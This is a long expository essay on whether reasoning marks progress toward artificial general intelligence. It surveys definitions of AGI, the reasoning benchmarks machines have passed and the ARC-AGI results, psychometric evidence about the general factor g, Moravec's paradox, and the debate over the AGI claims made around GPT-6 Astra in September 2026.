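# Reasoning as a milestone toward artificial general intelligence, and whether the goalposts have moved

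## What is meant by reasoning, general intelligence and a benchmark

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence, but there is no agreed definition. Researchers have long looked for one ability that would show a machine to be generally intelligent, and reasoning has been the leading candidate. They have written tests of reasoning, machines have passed many of them, and researchers have then written harder ones. Observers disagree about whether this history shows progress toward AGI, routine updating of the tests, or a refusal to admit that machines have already reached AGI.

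The disagreement became very public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, answered that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, agreed that Huang's post sounded like marketing, but also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped write one definition of AGI and was now arguing from a more demanding list. Huang is open to a similar charge. In March he had declared AGI on the test of whether an AI could create a $1 billion company,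 but in September he did not mention that test (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026).

Moving the goalposts means replacing a stated criterion after someone has met it, without a reason that already applied beforehand. Judging whether this has happened requires knowing the original criterion, which is harder to establish than it seems.

### Reasoning

Reasoning is reaching a conclusion by steps that combine what one knows, when one cannot simply recall the answer. The second condition is the harder one to check, because the answer alone does not show whether someone reasoned or remembered. For example, someone can get 408 for 17 × 24 by adding 17 × 20 to 17 × 4, which is reasoning, or by remembering it from school. Psychologists make a related distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence, the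 use of learned knowledge and skills.

There are several kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. If the library shuts on Mondays and today is Monday, then the library is shut. Induction infers a general rule from particular cases. A commuter whose bus has been late every wet morning this month expects it to be late on the next one. Abduction picks the explanation that best accounts for an observation, as when a woman comes home to a dripping umbrella in the hall and concludes that her housemate is back. Planning means working out a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. For example, a cook starts the rice before the fish so that both are hot when served.

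Only deduction guarantees its conclusion when the premises are true. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists deduction, induction and planning under "on-the-spot reasoning", along with working out what other people think and inferring an unstated rule from feedback. It does not list abduction, which is inferring the likely explanation for an observation. Most real problems mix these kinds of reasoning. A mechanic guesses which fault would explain a noise, deduces what else that fault would cause, and plans the order in which to check. Tests tend to mix them less. A puzzle that shows a few examples of a hidden rule and asks for the next case mostly tests induction, so a high score is weak evidence about the other kinds.

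### Four definitions of AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" has two origins. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, traces it to a little-noticed 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently in the early 2000s for a book about systems that would handle many kinds of problems, unlike the software of the day, which handled only one. The name caught on, but researchers defined it in quite different ways.

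Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version, the score of an agent π is Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can calculate K in general, so the score can be approximated but isn't usable as a test. The definition also doesn't specify what score would count as general intelligence. Legg has since given an informal threshold in an interview quoted by Kahn, saying that an AGI can "do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do".

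OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on work that somebody would pay for.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that covers the same range of mental abilities as a well-educated adult and is at least as good at them. They score ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory, each worth a tenth of the total. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed through a century of statistical work on mental tests. Marcus co-wrote the paper.

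The fourth definition comes from François Chollet's work on measuring intelligence. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests Chollet created, counts a system as AGI if it can learn any skill people can learn, just as efficiently. Under this definition, a system's existing knowledge doesn't count, only how much experience it needs to learn something new.

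The importance of reasoning varies across the four definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues give it one tenth of the total. In OpenAI's charter, it matters only to the extent that paid work depends on it. Chollet treats the ability to handle unfamiliar situations, which is close to reasoning, as nearly all of intelligence.

One system can therefore meet one definition and fail another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held if only task performance counted. It failed under the ten-ability definition and under Chollet's, and nobody had the labour-market evidence needed to judge it under the economic definition. This was one author's scoring, and part of it is out of date because it relied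 on a best competition result of 24 percent on the second ARC-AGI test, where leading models now score above 90 percent.

The split remains even with better models. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels when it ran with OpenAI's own memory features. That is human-level efficiency on Chollet's kind of measure, at least within those games. But the Forrester analysts observe that Astra loses what it learns in a session when the session ends. Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of their total score to storing new information in long-term memory, so a system that retains nothing cannot reach their 100 percent. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 earned none of that tenth in 2025 and scored 57 percent overall. Other people set a lower standard. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president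 whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, holds that AGI came with the first large language models, because people could give them an open-ended range of tasks.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) helps explain why this happens. To call a system general, one has to specify a set of tasks, the weight of each task, a way to score performance, and the resources the system may use. Generality is then average performance over those tasks within that resource budget, so two people who weight the tasks differently will get different numbers for the same machine. The definitions above differ in their choices of weights and budgets. Legg and Hutter weight tasks by simplicity, OpenAI weights them by economic value, and Hendrycks and colleagues divide the weight into ten equal shares, while Chollet focuses on the budget of experience. Majumdar concludes that a claim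 of AGI without these details is undefined. That seems too strong for ordinary purposes, since the weights would hardly matter if a machine beat people at everything, but they do matter now because current systems perform very unevenly across tasks.

### Language models and reasoning models

The systems in question are language models, programs that take in a stretch of text and compute a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers make a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing. As Musser explains, predicting the next word well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. For example, the last line of a detective story is easier to predict for someone who has worked out who did it.

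An ordinary language model begins its answer straight away. This works for naming a capital city but works badly for a long calculation, because the model does only a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, which give it more computation and a place to keep partial results. Developers usually train models to do this through reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and the training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely, without anyone having to write the steps out for it. After enough rounds, the model tends to break problems into parts, check its results and abandon approaches that aren't working. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September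 2024.

Many such models now have a setting for how much reasoning they do, which can make a large difference to their scores. Under ARC Prize's standard conditions, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3 at low effort and 62.7 percent at the maximum. A higher setting does not always produce a higher score, since the model scored 35.2 percent with the setting at "none", about twice its score at low effort.

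### Benchmarks and what can go wrong with them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems with each other and with people. The scoring rule matters as much as the tasks. ARC-AGI-3, for example, scores systems on how many actions they need as well as whether they finish a game. ARC Prize set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public.

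A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. In ARC Prize's *Results* for October and November 2026, five entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the series. That score still shows that the models can solve the puzzles, but it can't be used to rank them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, puts the usual time to saturation for leading benchmarks at under two years. Language models largely drafted the study, and researchers then checked it. Once a benchmark is saturated, someone has to write a harder one, which from the outside looks like moving the goalposts, whatever the motive.

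A second problem is contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Like one of the two people who gave the same answer to 17 × 24, a contaminated model may be recalling an answer that it seems to have reasoned out. Because developers train on so much of the internet, any published question may be in the training data. The main defence is to keep test questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the ARC-AGI competition, gives record scores only for tasks that the organisers have kept from the public. This guards against leaked questions, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of home-made puzzles in the same style.

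Scores also depend on the harness, the software that controls a model's input, memory and tools during a test. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it saved. The other harness preserved its internal reasoning state between requests and compressed long histories. At maximum effort, the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 98.6 percent with the other. Its best result at any setting was 99.9 percent. Readers need both scores, because the standard one is better for comparing companies and the other is closer to what a customer would get from the product.

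A fresh, secret and fairly run benchmark still needs construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Long multiplication is a reasonable test of whether a ten-year-old understands arithmetic, but not of whether a pocket calculator does. The link between score and ability holds for children because of how they learn, and no one has shown that it carries over to machines. Aguilera Briones applies this point to the ten-ability definition, arguing that a century of experience with human test-takers makes the procedures repeatable but does not establish that the same items measure the same thing in a language model. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales raised a related worry about Astra in an interview with Information Age. Walsh said that ARC-AGI-3 covers fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which is one part of AGI, and that there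 will probably never be a single test for the whole.

### Four views and four questions

People who accept all these definitions can still read the history of reasoning tests in different ways. The main views are:

- Reasoning does mark general intelligence, so machines that reason better are closer to AGI.
- Machines have passed the tests, and critics have changed the tests to avoid admitting it.
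- Rewriting a test once systems can pass it is sound measurement.
- Passing tests was never the criterion. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that the idea of AGI has always centred on flexibility in the real world, which benchmark scores do not capture.

Some of these are compatible; ARC Prize, for one, could happily sign up to both the first and the third. They part on four questions:

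- Did anyone's stated criterion change after a machine had met it?
- Do high scores show that a system reasons?
- Does skill at reasoning come with other abilities?
- What can one infer from reasoning scores about when AGI will arrive?

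## The case for reasoning as the mark of general intelligence

People who treat reasoning as the mark of general intelligence make three separate arguments. The first draws on old ideas about what a machine could never do and on the first programs that seemed to do it. The second draws on the statistics of human mental tests, and the third on what a system that can reason should be able to do next.

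### Reason as a universal instrument

In the fifth part of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined machines that looked and behaved like people, and proposed two ways to tell them apart from us. First, a machine might utter words, and even cry out when someone touched it in a certain place, but it could not arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, which even the dullest person can do. Second, a machine might do some things better than any person, but it would fail at others, because each of its actions would need its own arrangement of parts. Reason, he argued, is a "universal instrument" that works on every occasion.

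On this argument, excelling at one task is not evidence of reason. A clock keeps better time than a person, and Descartes took such uneven skill, in both clocks and animals, as a sign that they lack reason. The argument's weak point is its premise that a machine needs separate parts for separate actions, because a computer can run any program on the same hardware. This doesn't settle whether a single program could do what Descartes thought only reason could.

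The Logic Theorist, a 1956 program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, looked for proofs in symbolic logic, at about the difficulty of school geometry. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) reports its results on the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. It proved 38 of them, about half in under a minute each. The program kept every theorem it proved for use in later proofs, which helped it a great deal. It proved one theorem in about ten seconds when it could use all the earlier ones, but found no proof when it had only the axioms. Adding one helpful theorem to the axioms worked much as a hint does for a person, and the program found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes.

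The Logic Theorist proved theorems in minutes that would have taken hundreds or thousands of years with the best exhaustive method Newell and colleagues could devise. It was faster because it used heuristics, rules of thumb about which steps are worth trying. The researchers concluded that selective search, made up of simple mechanical steps, was enough to explain a kind of thinking that people had found mysterious.

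The Logic Theorist could only do logic. Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, presented a successor, the General Problem Solver, which kept the search method separate from the facts about any particular subject. The method, means-ends analysis, compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and applies an operation that reduces it. Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, illustrated the method with simple algebra. For the equation 5x + 3 = 2x + 15, the goal is an equation with x alone on the left and a number on the right.

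1. There is an unwanted 2x on the right, so subtract 2x from both sides. This gives 3x + 3 = 15.
2. There is an unwanted 3 on the left, so subtract 3 from both sides. This gives 3x = 12.
3. The x still has a 3 in front of it, so divide both sides by 3. This gives x = 4.

Someone could also find the answer by trying one number after another, but here each step removes a difference, so no step is wasted. When the right operation wasn't available yet, the General Problem Solver treated making it available as a new problem and applied the same method to that, much as someone who wants to paint a ceiling first has to find a ladder.

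Newell and Simon concluded from work like this that any system able to store and manipulate symbols has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system goes straight to its goal when it knows what to do, and searches when it doesn't. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, still treated means-ends analysis as a general description of how human thought is organised, but added that it needed an account of how people improve with practice.

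The General Problem Solver was less general than its name suggests, because it could start only after a person had described the possible situations, the operations and the differences that mattered. Logic and algebra come with such descriptions, as does chess, the period's favourite test of thought. Someone deciding whether to change jobs has no list of legal moves, and much of the thinking goes into working out the options. In their 1976 paper, Newell and Simon conceded that how a system could build its own description of a problem was still a research question. Their programs are therefore good evidence that selective search is part of reasoning, but much weaker evidence that it is the universal instrument.

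### The general factor in human test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, marks in Classics and French correlated at 0.83. Even French marks and the ability to tell musical pitches apart correlated at 0.65. Psychologists have found the same pattern in mental tests ever since, and they summarise it with a single statistical dimension called the general factor, or *g*. According to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in intelligence tests.

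A factor loading measures how closely a particular test follows the factor. In the usual model, a person's score on a test is

X = α + λξ + ε

where ξ is the person's standing on the factor and λ is the test's loading. The constant α reflects how easy the test is, and ε covers everything else, such as luck and skills that only this test needs. If all scores are on a standard scale, the loading is simply the correlation between the test and the factor, and its square is the share of the variation in scores that the factor accounts for.

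In a Scottish sample that took the Wechsler adult intelligence test, for example, the vocabulary section had a loading of 0.83 on *g*, so *g* accounted for 69 percent of the variation in vocabulary scores. A timed section on matching symbols to digits had a loading of 0.48, so *g* accounted for only 23 percent of the variation in its scores. If *g* is all that two tests have in common, their expected correlation is the product of their loadings. A section that asks how two things are alike had a loading of 0.80, so its expected correlation with vocabulary was about 0.66, and the observed correlation was 0.67.

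Tests of fluid reasoning have loadings near the top of the range. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, which date from the 1930s, each item is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and choose the missing shape. The test's loading is usually around 0.80, and *The Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices in Healthy Children* notes that many psychologists regard it as the purest measure of fluid intelligence. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* reports that the Wechsler sections with higher loadings are generally better predictors of school grades. A short reasoning test therefore gives useful information about abilities it doesn't directly test. This finding directly influenced AI testing. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Chollet drew on Raven's matrices when he designed the first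 ARC-AGI puzzles.

Even for people, though, reasoning doesn't stand out in the data. Vocabulary has about the same loading as Raven's matrices, and vocabulary is mostly learned knowledge. One plausible explanation is that people who reason well learn more words from the same conversations and books, so a person's score on one test helps predict their score on the other. A language model learns its vocabulary from an enormous amount of text, and nobody would infer from its knowledge of rare words that it can solve matrices.

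It is also unclear whether *g* is an ability at all. Conway and colleagues defend a theory in which each test draws on several mental processes, no single process is necessary for all tests, and scores correlate because the sets of processes overlap. If so, *g* is more like a price index, which summarises many prices without causing any of them. The correlations fit both this theory and the view that *g* is an ability. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* similarly argues that *g* explains differences between people well but does not help explain how the mind works inside.

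A correlation between people's abilities describes how people differ from one another and depends on everything they have in common, so it may not hold when the test-taker is a machine. For example, schoolchildren who run fast also tend to jump well because both skills depend on leg strength and fitness, but a car is faster than all of them and can't jump.

The pattern is much weaker even within one person. For *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) gave 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties nine tasks of speed and memory on about 100 days over six months. If *g* described how each person's mind works, someone's good days on one task should have been good days on the rest. To some extent they were, but the general factor was much less prominent within people than between them, and the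 pattern of correlations between tasks varied from person to person.

In the same experiment, scores on the working-memory tasks became a poorer guide to how well people reasoned as they got used to the tasks. At the start, the scores correlated with a separate measure of reasoning at between 0.82 and 0.96, depending on how long each item stayed on the screen. After 100 days of practice the range was 0.50 to 0.68, although the drop was not statistically significant in one of the three timing conditions. Language models get far more practice than this on test-like material.

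Measurement invariance is psychologists' formal condition for carrying a test over from one group to another. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. The condition requires that F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ), meaning that test-takers with the same underlying ability ξ should have the same distribution of scores X whichever group they belong to. Researchers can check a weaker version by comparing each group's loadings, which measure how strongly each item is related to the ability. Without such a check, Sühr and colleagues argue, a language model's IQ score is like the reading from a heart monitor strapped to a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse.

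*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that AI models do have a general factor of their own, which captures 90 percent of the variance across the five core benchmarks. Researchers needed data on models to establish this, because it could not be inferred from the human evidence. I think the psychometric argument is therefore a good reason to look for a link between reasoning and other abilities in machines, but not to assume one.

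### Working out what nobody taught

The functional argument, which doesn't depend on human statistics, is that a system that reasons can combine what it knows to reach answers its training never contained, which a system that only recalls things can't do. Someone who knows that bleach gives off a poisonous gas when it meets acid, and who reads on a bottle of descaler that it contains acid, can work out that the two should never be mixed. Reasoning also helps with learning, because a system that can identify what it doesn't know and plan how to find out can pick up new skills without waiting for its developers to teach them. If this is right, reasoning differs from abilities such as vision or memory, because a machine that had it would get the others sooner.

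Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, built a research programme on this idea and presented it in a lecture at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019. He borrowed two terms popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 is fast, intuitive thinking, such as recognising a friend's face, and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking, such as doing long division. Bengio argued that neural networks had become good at System 1 but needed System 2 to cope with situations unlike their training data. Similarly, a French driver newly arrived in Britain has to think about every turn for the first few days, because habit would put the car on the wrong side of the road.

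OpenAI turned the argument into a ladder. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its staff five levels of progress towards AGI:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which can solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions on someone's behalf.
4. Innovators, which can help with invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

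OpenAI described a reasoner as able to do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. OpenAI placed itself on the first level of its scale, close to the second. The scale puts reasoning before action and invention, which assumes that the functional argument is right.

Two months later OpenAI released o1. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 got 74 percent of the problems right with one attempt at each, against 12 percent for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that reaching the second level would make the third, agents, come relatively quickly. An agent followed in February 2025, when OpenAI released deep research, which searches the web and writes reports. It ran on a version of o3, a successor to o1.

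This sequence fits the functional argument, but it doesn't show that reasoning led to the other skills. OpenAI had also trained deep research on browsing tasks, so its skill as an agent came partly from that training. When OpenAI asked people to compare answers from an early version of o1 with GPT-4o's, they strongly preferred o1's in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not in some language tasks such as personal writing.

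Reasoning is also limited in principle because it needs information to work with. However long a system thinks, it cannot work out what a customer ordered if it has no access to the order. Some skills also seem to come only with practice, since someone can understand the physics of a bicycle perfectly and still be unable to ride one.

### Moravec's paradox

The bicycle example illustrates the standing objection to this view. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Others noticed the same thing in the 1980s, but it is known as Moravec's paradox.

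In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Many researchers shared this optimism and assumed that with logic and algebra nearly solved, vision and common sense would soon follow, but they didn't. The roboticist Rodney Brooks blamed the early researchers' idea of intelligence, which he described as whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging. The creators of the Logic Theorist had acknowledged the gap in 1958, writing that their theory avoided most questions about the senses and movement.

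Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, moving and avoiding danger for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these abilities so well that people don't notice using them. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It feels hard because people are still bad at it, though the problems themselves may be fairly simple. Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", which works only because much older and mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. If so, a machine with reasoning alone lacks the knowledge that makes human reasoning work, and the functional argument has the dependence backwards.

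Moravec's paradox also exposes a gap in the psychometric argument. Nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test can see the page and hold the pencil. Because these abilities hardly vary among test-takers, they contribute almost nothing to *g*, however much thinking depends on them. Designers of reasoning tests for machines often remove perception on purpose. The first two sets of ARC-AGI puzzles use small grids and only ten colours, which Vahdati and colleagues say keeps the perceptual difficulty low. This isolates reasoning better, but it also lets a system do well without the abilities that Moravec thought were hard for machines.

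Moravec's case also has weaknesses. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the paradox reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both, attract little research. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so what is hard for people is bound to look easy for machines, and vice versa.

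The evolutionary explanation also concerns reverse engineering, in which engineers have to understand a skill before they can build it. Machine learning largely avoids this step, because developers need plenty of examples of the skill but not a theory of how it works. Success then depends on the supply of examples. There are plenty of photographs, but few recordings of what a hand feels as it picks up a wet glass.

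Progress in computer vision fits this reply. In the standard ImageNet contest, a program had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph from 1,000 categories. The winning neural network was wrong about 15 percent of the time in 2012, and by 2015 the best had an error rate below 4 percent. A person who had practised the task was wrong about 5 percent of the time. The comparison was narrow and involved essentially one human, but recognising everyday objects was the sort of task that programs had failed at in the 1980s.

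Robots have improved more slowly, but in the same direction. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its robot model π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data, where it tidied kitchens and bedrooms with some mistakes. The model did better the more homes its training covered, and with about 100 homes it came close to a version trained in the test home itself. If the main obstacle were a shortage of examples, one would expect this steady improvement with more data.

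These results seriously weaken the paradox as a forecast of what machines will be unable to do. They support the functional argument much less, because the machines learned to see and grasp from images and demonstrations, not by reasoning out how to do it. The best support for the functional argument comes from Gemini Robotics 1.5, which Google DeepMind released in September 2025. This model writes out its next steps in words before it moves, and Google DeepMind found that this made it notably better at tasks with several stages, such as sorting laundry by colour. Reasoning helped the robot decide which pile each shirt went in, but it had learned how to pick up a shirt by training on recordings of robots moving.

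## The view that the tests have been passed and the critics have moved them

Some researchers think a machine can be generally intelligent even if it has trouble with shirts and wet glasses. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models already amount to AGI by reasonable standards. The four come from philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. They think that critics demand more of machines than anyone demands of people, and that some critics raise the demand whenever a machine meets it.

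### The argument from behaviour

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They take this to require both breadth, which is ability across several domains (such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work), and depth, which is strong performance within each. They set no exact threshold because they think any would be arbitrary, and rely on clear cases instead. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it even though it calculates better than any human.

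They then reject requirements that individual people would fail. Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, lists perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike way of thinking, and superhuman ability. People consider a good doctor generally intelligent even if she can't read music. Chen and colleagues likewise don't think the false statements that models sometimes make rule out general intelligence, since people misremember things too. A reader of the philosophy blog Daily Nous, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, replied that a professor can usually tell you where her knowledge runs out, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. That is a fair complaint about reliability, but many people are also confident when they are wrong.

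The next step is about evidence. People don't look inside a colleague's head to check that she understands her work. They infer it from what she says and does and from the problems she solves. No single test settles the matter, but the evidence adds up, and Chen and colleagues think it should add up in the same way for machines. They sort it into three tiers:

1. Turing-test level, which means basic literacy and adequate conversation.
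2. Expert level, which means gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. Superhuman level, which means revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They judged that leading models had reached the first two tiers. In a 2025 Turing test at UC San Diego, for example, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they did the real people. The argument doesn't depend on whether models have reached the third tier, which hardly any person has.

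The argument rests on consistency. People credit a stranger with general intelligence after a few minutes' conversation, and there is much more evidence than that for the models. Anyone who still denies that the models have general intelligence therefore has to name a relevant difference between them and the stranger.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had made a simpler version of the case in 2023, in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use, but it was already general, and later computers only improved on it. Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. A person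 who loses speech through brain damage may still do mathematics and play chess, but he thinks language and reasoning aren't cleanly separated in a language model.

One weakness of the comparison with ENIAC is that nobody can prove a language model is general the way they can with a computer. Alan Turing defined generality in computers mathematically. A universal machine can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, given a description of that machine. Intelligence has no equivalent definition, and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, doubted that Turing would have applied the same idea to it.

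### Retreating hypotheses and the AI effect

Critics have often called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them. If so, the models should fail on problems that are really new. Chen and colleagues think results such as the olympiad medals have refuted this prediction. Some critics respond by predicting failure on slightly harder problems, and Chen and colleagues charge that a hypothesis revised this way after each new success is a dogma.

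The charge of moving the goalposts is fair against a critic who keeps making the same prediction and learns nothing when it fails. But a critic can also have a good reason to abandon a test, because a machine's success sometimes shows that the test was easier than it looked. Chess programs beat the world champion largely by searching millions of positions a second, which taught researchers that playing chess well doesn't require general intelligence.

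AI researchers have complained for decades that critics stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, which they call the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of the field, described critics who responded to each new program by saying that what it did wasn't thinking. Rodney Brooks said this happens because a piece of intelligence stops seeming magical once researchers work out how to do it, and people then call it just a computation. The best-known version of the complaint is a line attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler said that he had been misquoted, and that he had defined intelligence, not AI, as whatever machines haven't done yet.

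If Tesler's line were taken literally as a definition, machine intelligence would be impossible, because any ability would stop counting as intelligence once a machine had it. The line is more plausible as a description of people, and experimenters have since found something similar in members of the public. That doesn't settle whether the critics are right. If they would dismiss a program whether or not it was thinking, their dismissal isn't evidence either way. Some critics also deny that they have retreated. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, for example, replied to Chen and colleagues that passing tests was never the criterion.

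Musser notes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after each advance to keep the two apart, whereas the leading companies are now trying to remove it.

### The declarations of September 2026

Greg Brockman's statements at the launch of GPT-6 Astra were less definite than the headlines about them. When reporters asked whether this model could mark the arrival of AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model", Axios reported. He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left readers to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and pointed out that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft no longer depended on it, according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras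 Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

He was equally vague about the date. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. He added that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it hadn't turned out that way.

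Jensen Huang wrote, without qualification, "AGI has arrived." According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. Huang's company, Nvidia, had supplied the chips that trained Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. He had a large financial interest in people believing him, though that doesn't make him wrong.

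The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on the subject, examined both men's statements a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had "specified a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold". It also found that no test of AGI is generally accepted, so it compared Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests, including Turing's imitation game and Steve Wozniak's test of whether a robot can make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Astra had never been tested for some of the abilities on the list. The society also warned against combining the abilities of different systems. Within days of the two statements, for instance, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but credited it to an internal model more capable than Astra.

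The Next Web, however, reports that Brockman used OpenAI's own definition of AGI, systems that are generally smarter than humans. Even if he did, the AGI Society's complaint mostly stands, because that definition doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what evidence would be enough. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman said that people have their own definitions and that the term is "almost this blurry thing".

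The executives' declarations therefore add very little to the case that Chen and colleagues had made seven months earlier. Because the executives don't name a standard, their claim can't be shown to be wrong, which is the same fault that Chen and colleagues find in critics who keep changing theirs.

### Look-up tables and fake fruit

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objects to the opening definition. He describes a machine that looks up its replies in an enormous table listing every possible conversation and a good reply to each. The machine could handle any task that people can set through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that intelligence can't simply be a matter of behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block made much the same argument in 1981, long before language models could hold a conversation, so critics didn't invent it to deny the models' success.

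Nobody could build the table. For conversations of only 1,000 characters in a 30-character alphabet, it would need about 30^1000 entries, or roughly 10^1477, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter because the example makes a conceptual point. He is right that it defeats a definition of intelligence as behaviour, but it does much less to weaken behaviour as evidence of intelligence. A voice on the telephone could in principle be a recording by someone who guessed everything the caller would say, but a caller who gets sensible answers to a dozen unusual questions can safely ignore that possibility.

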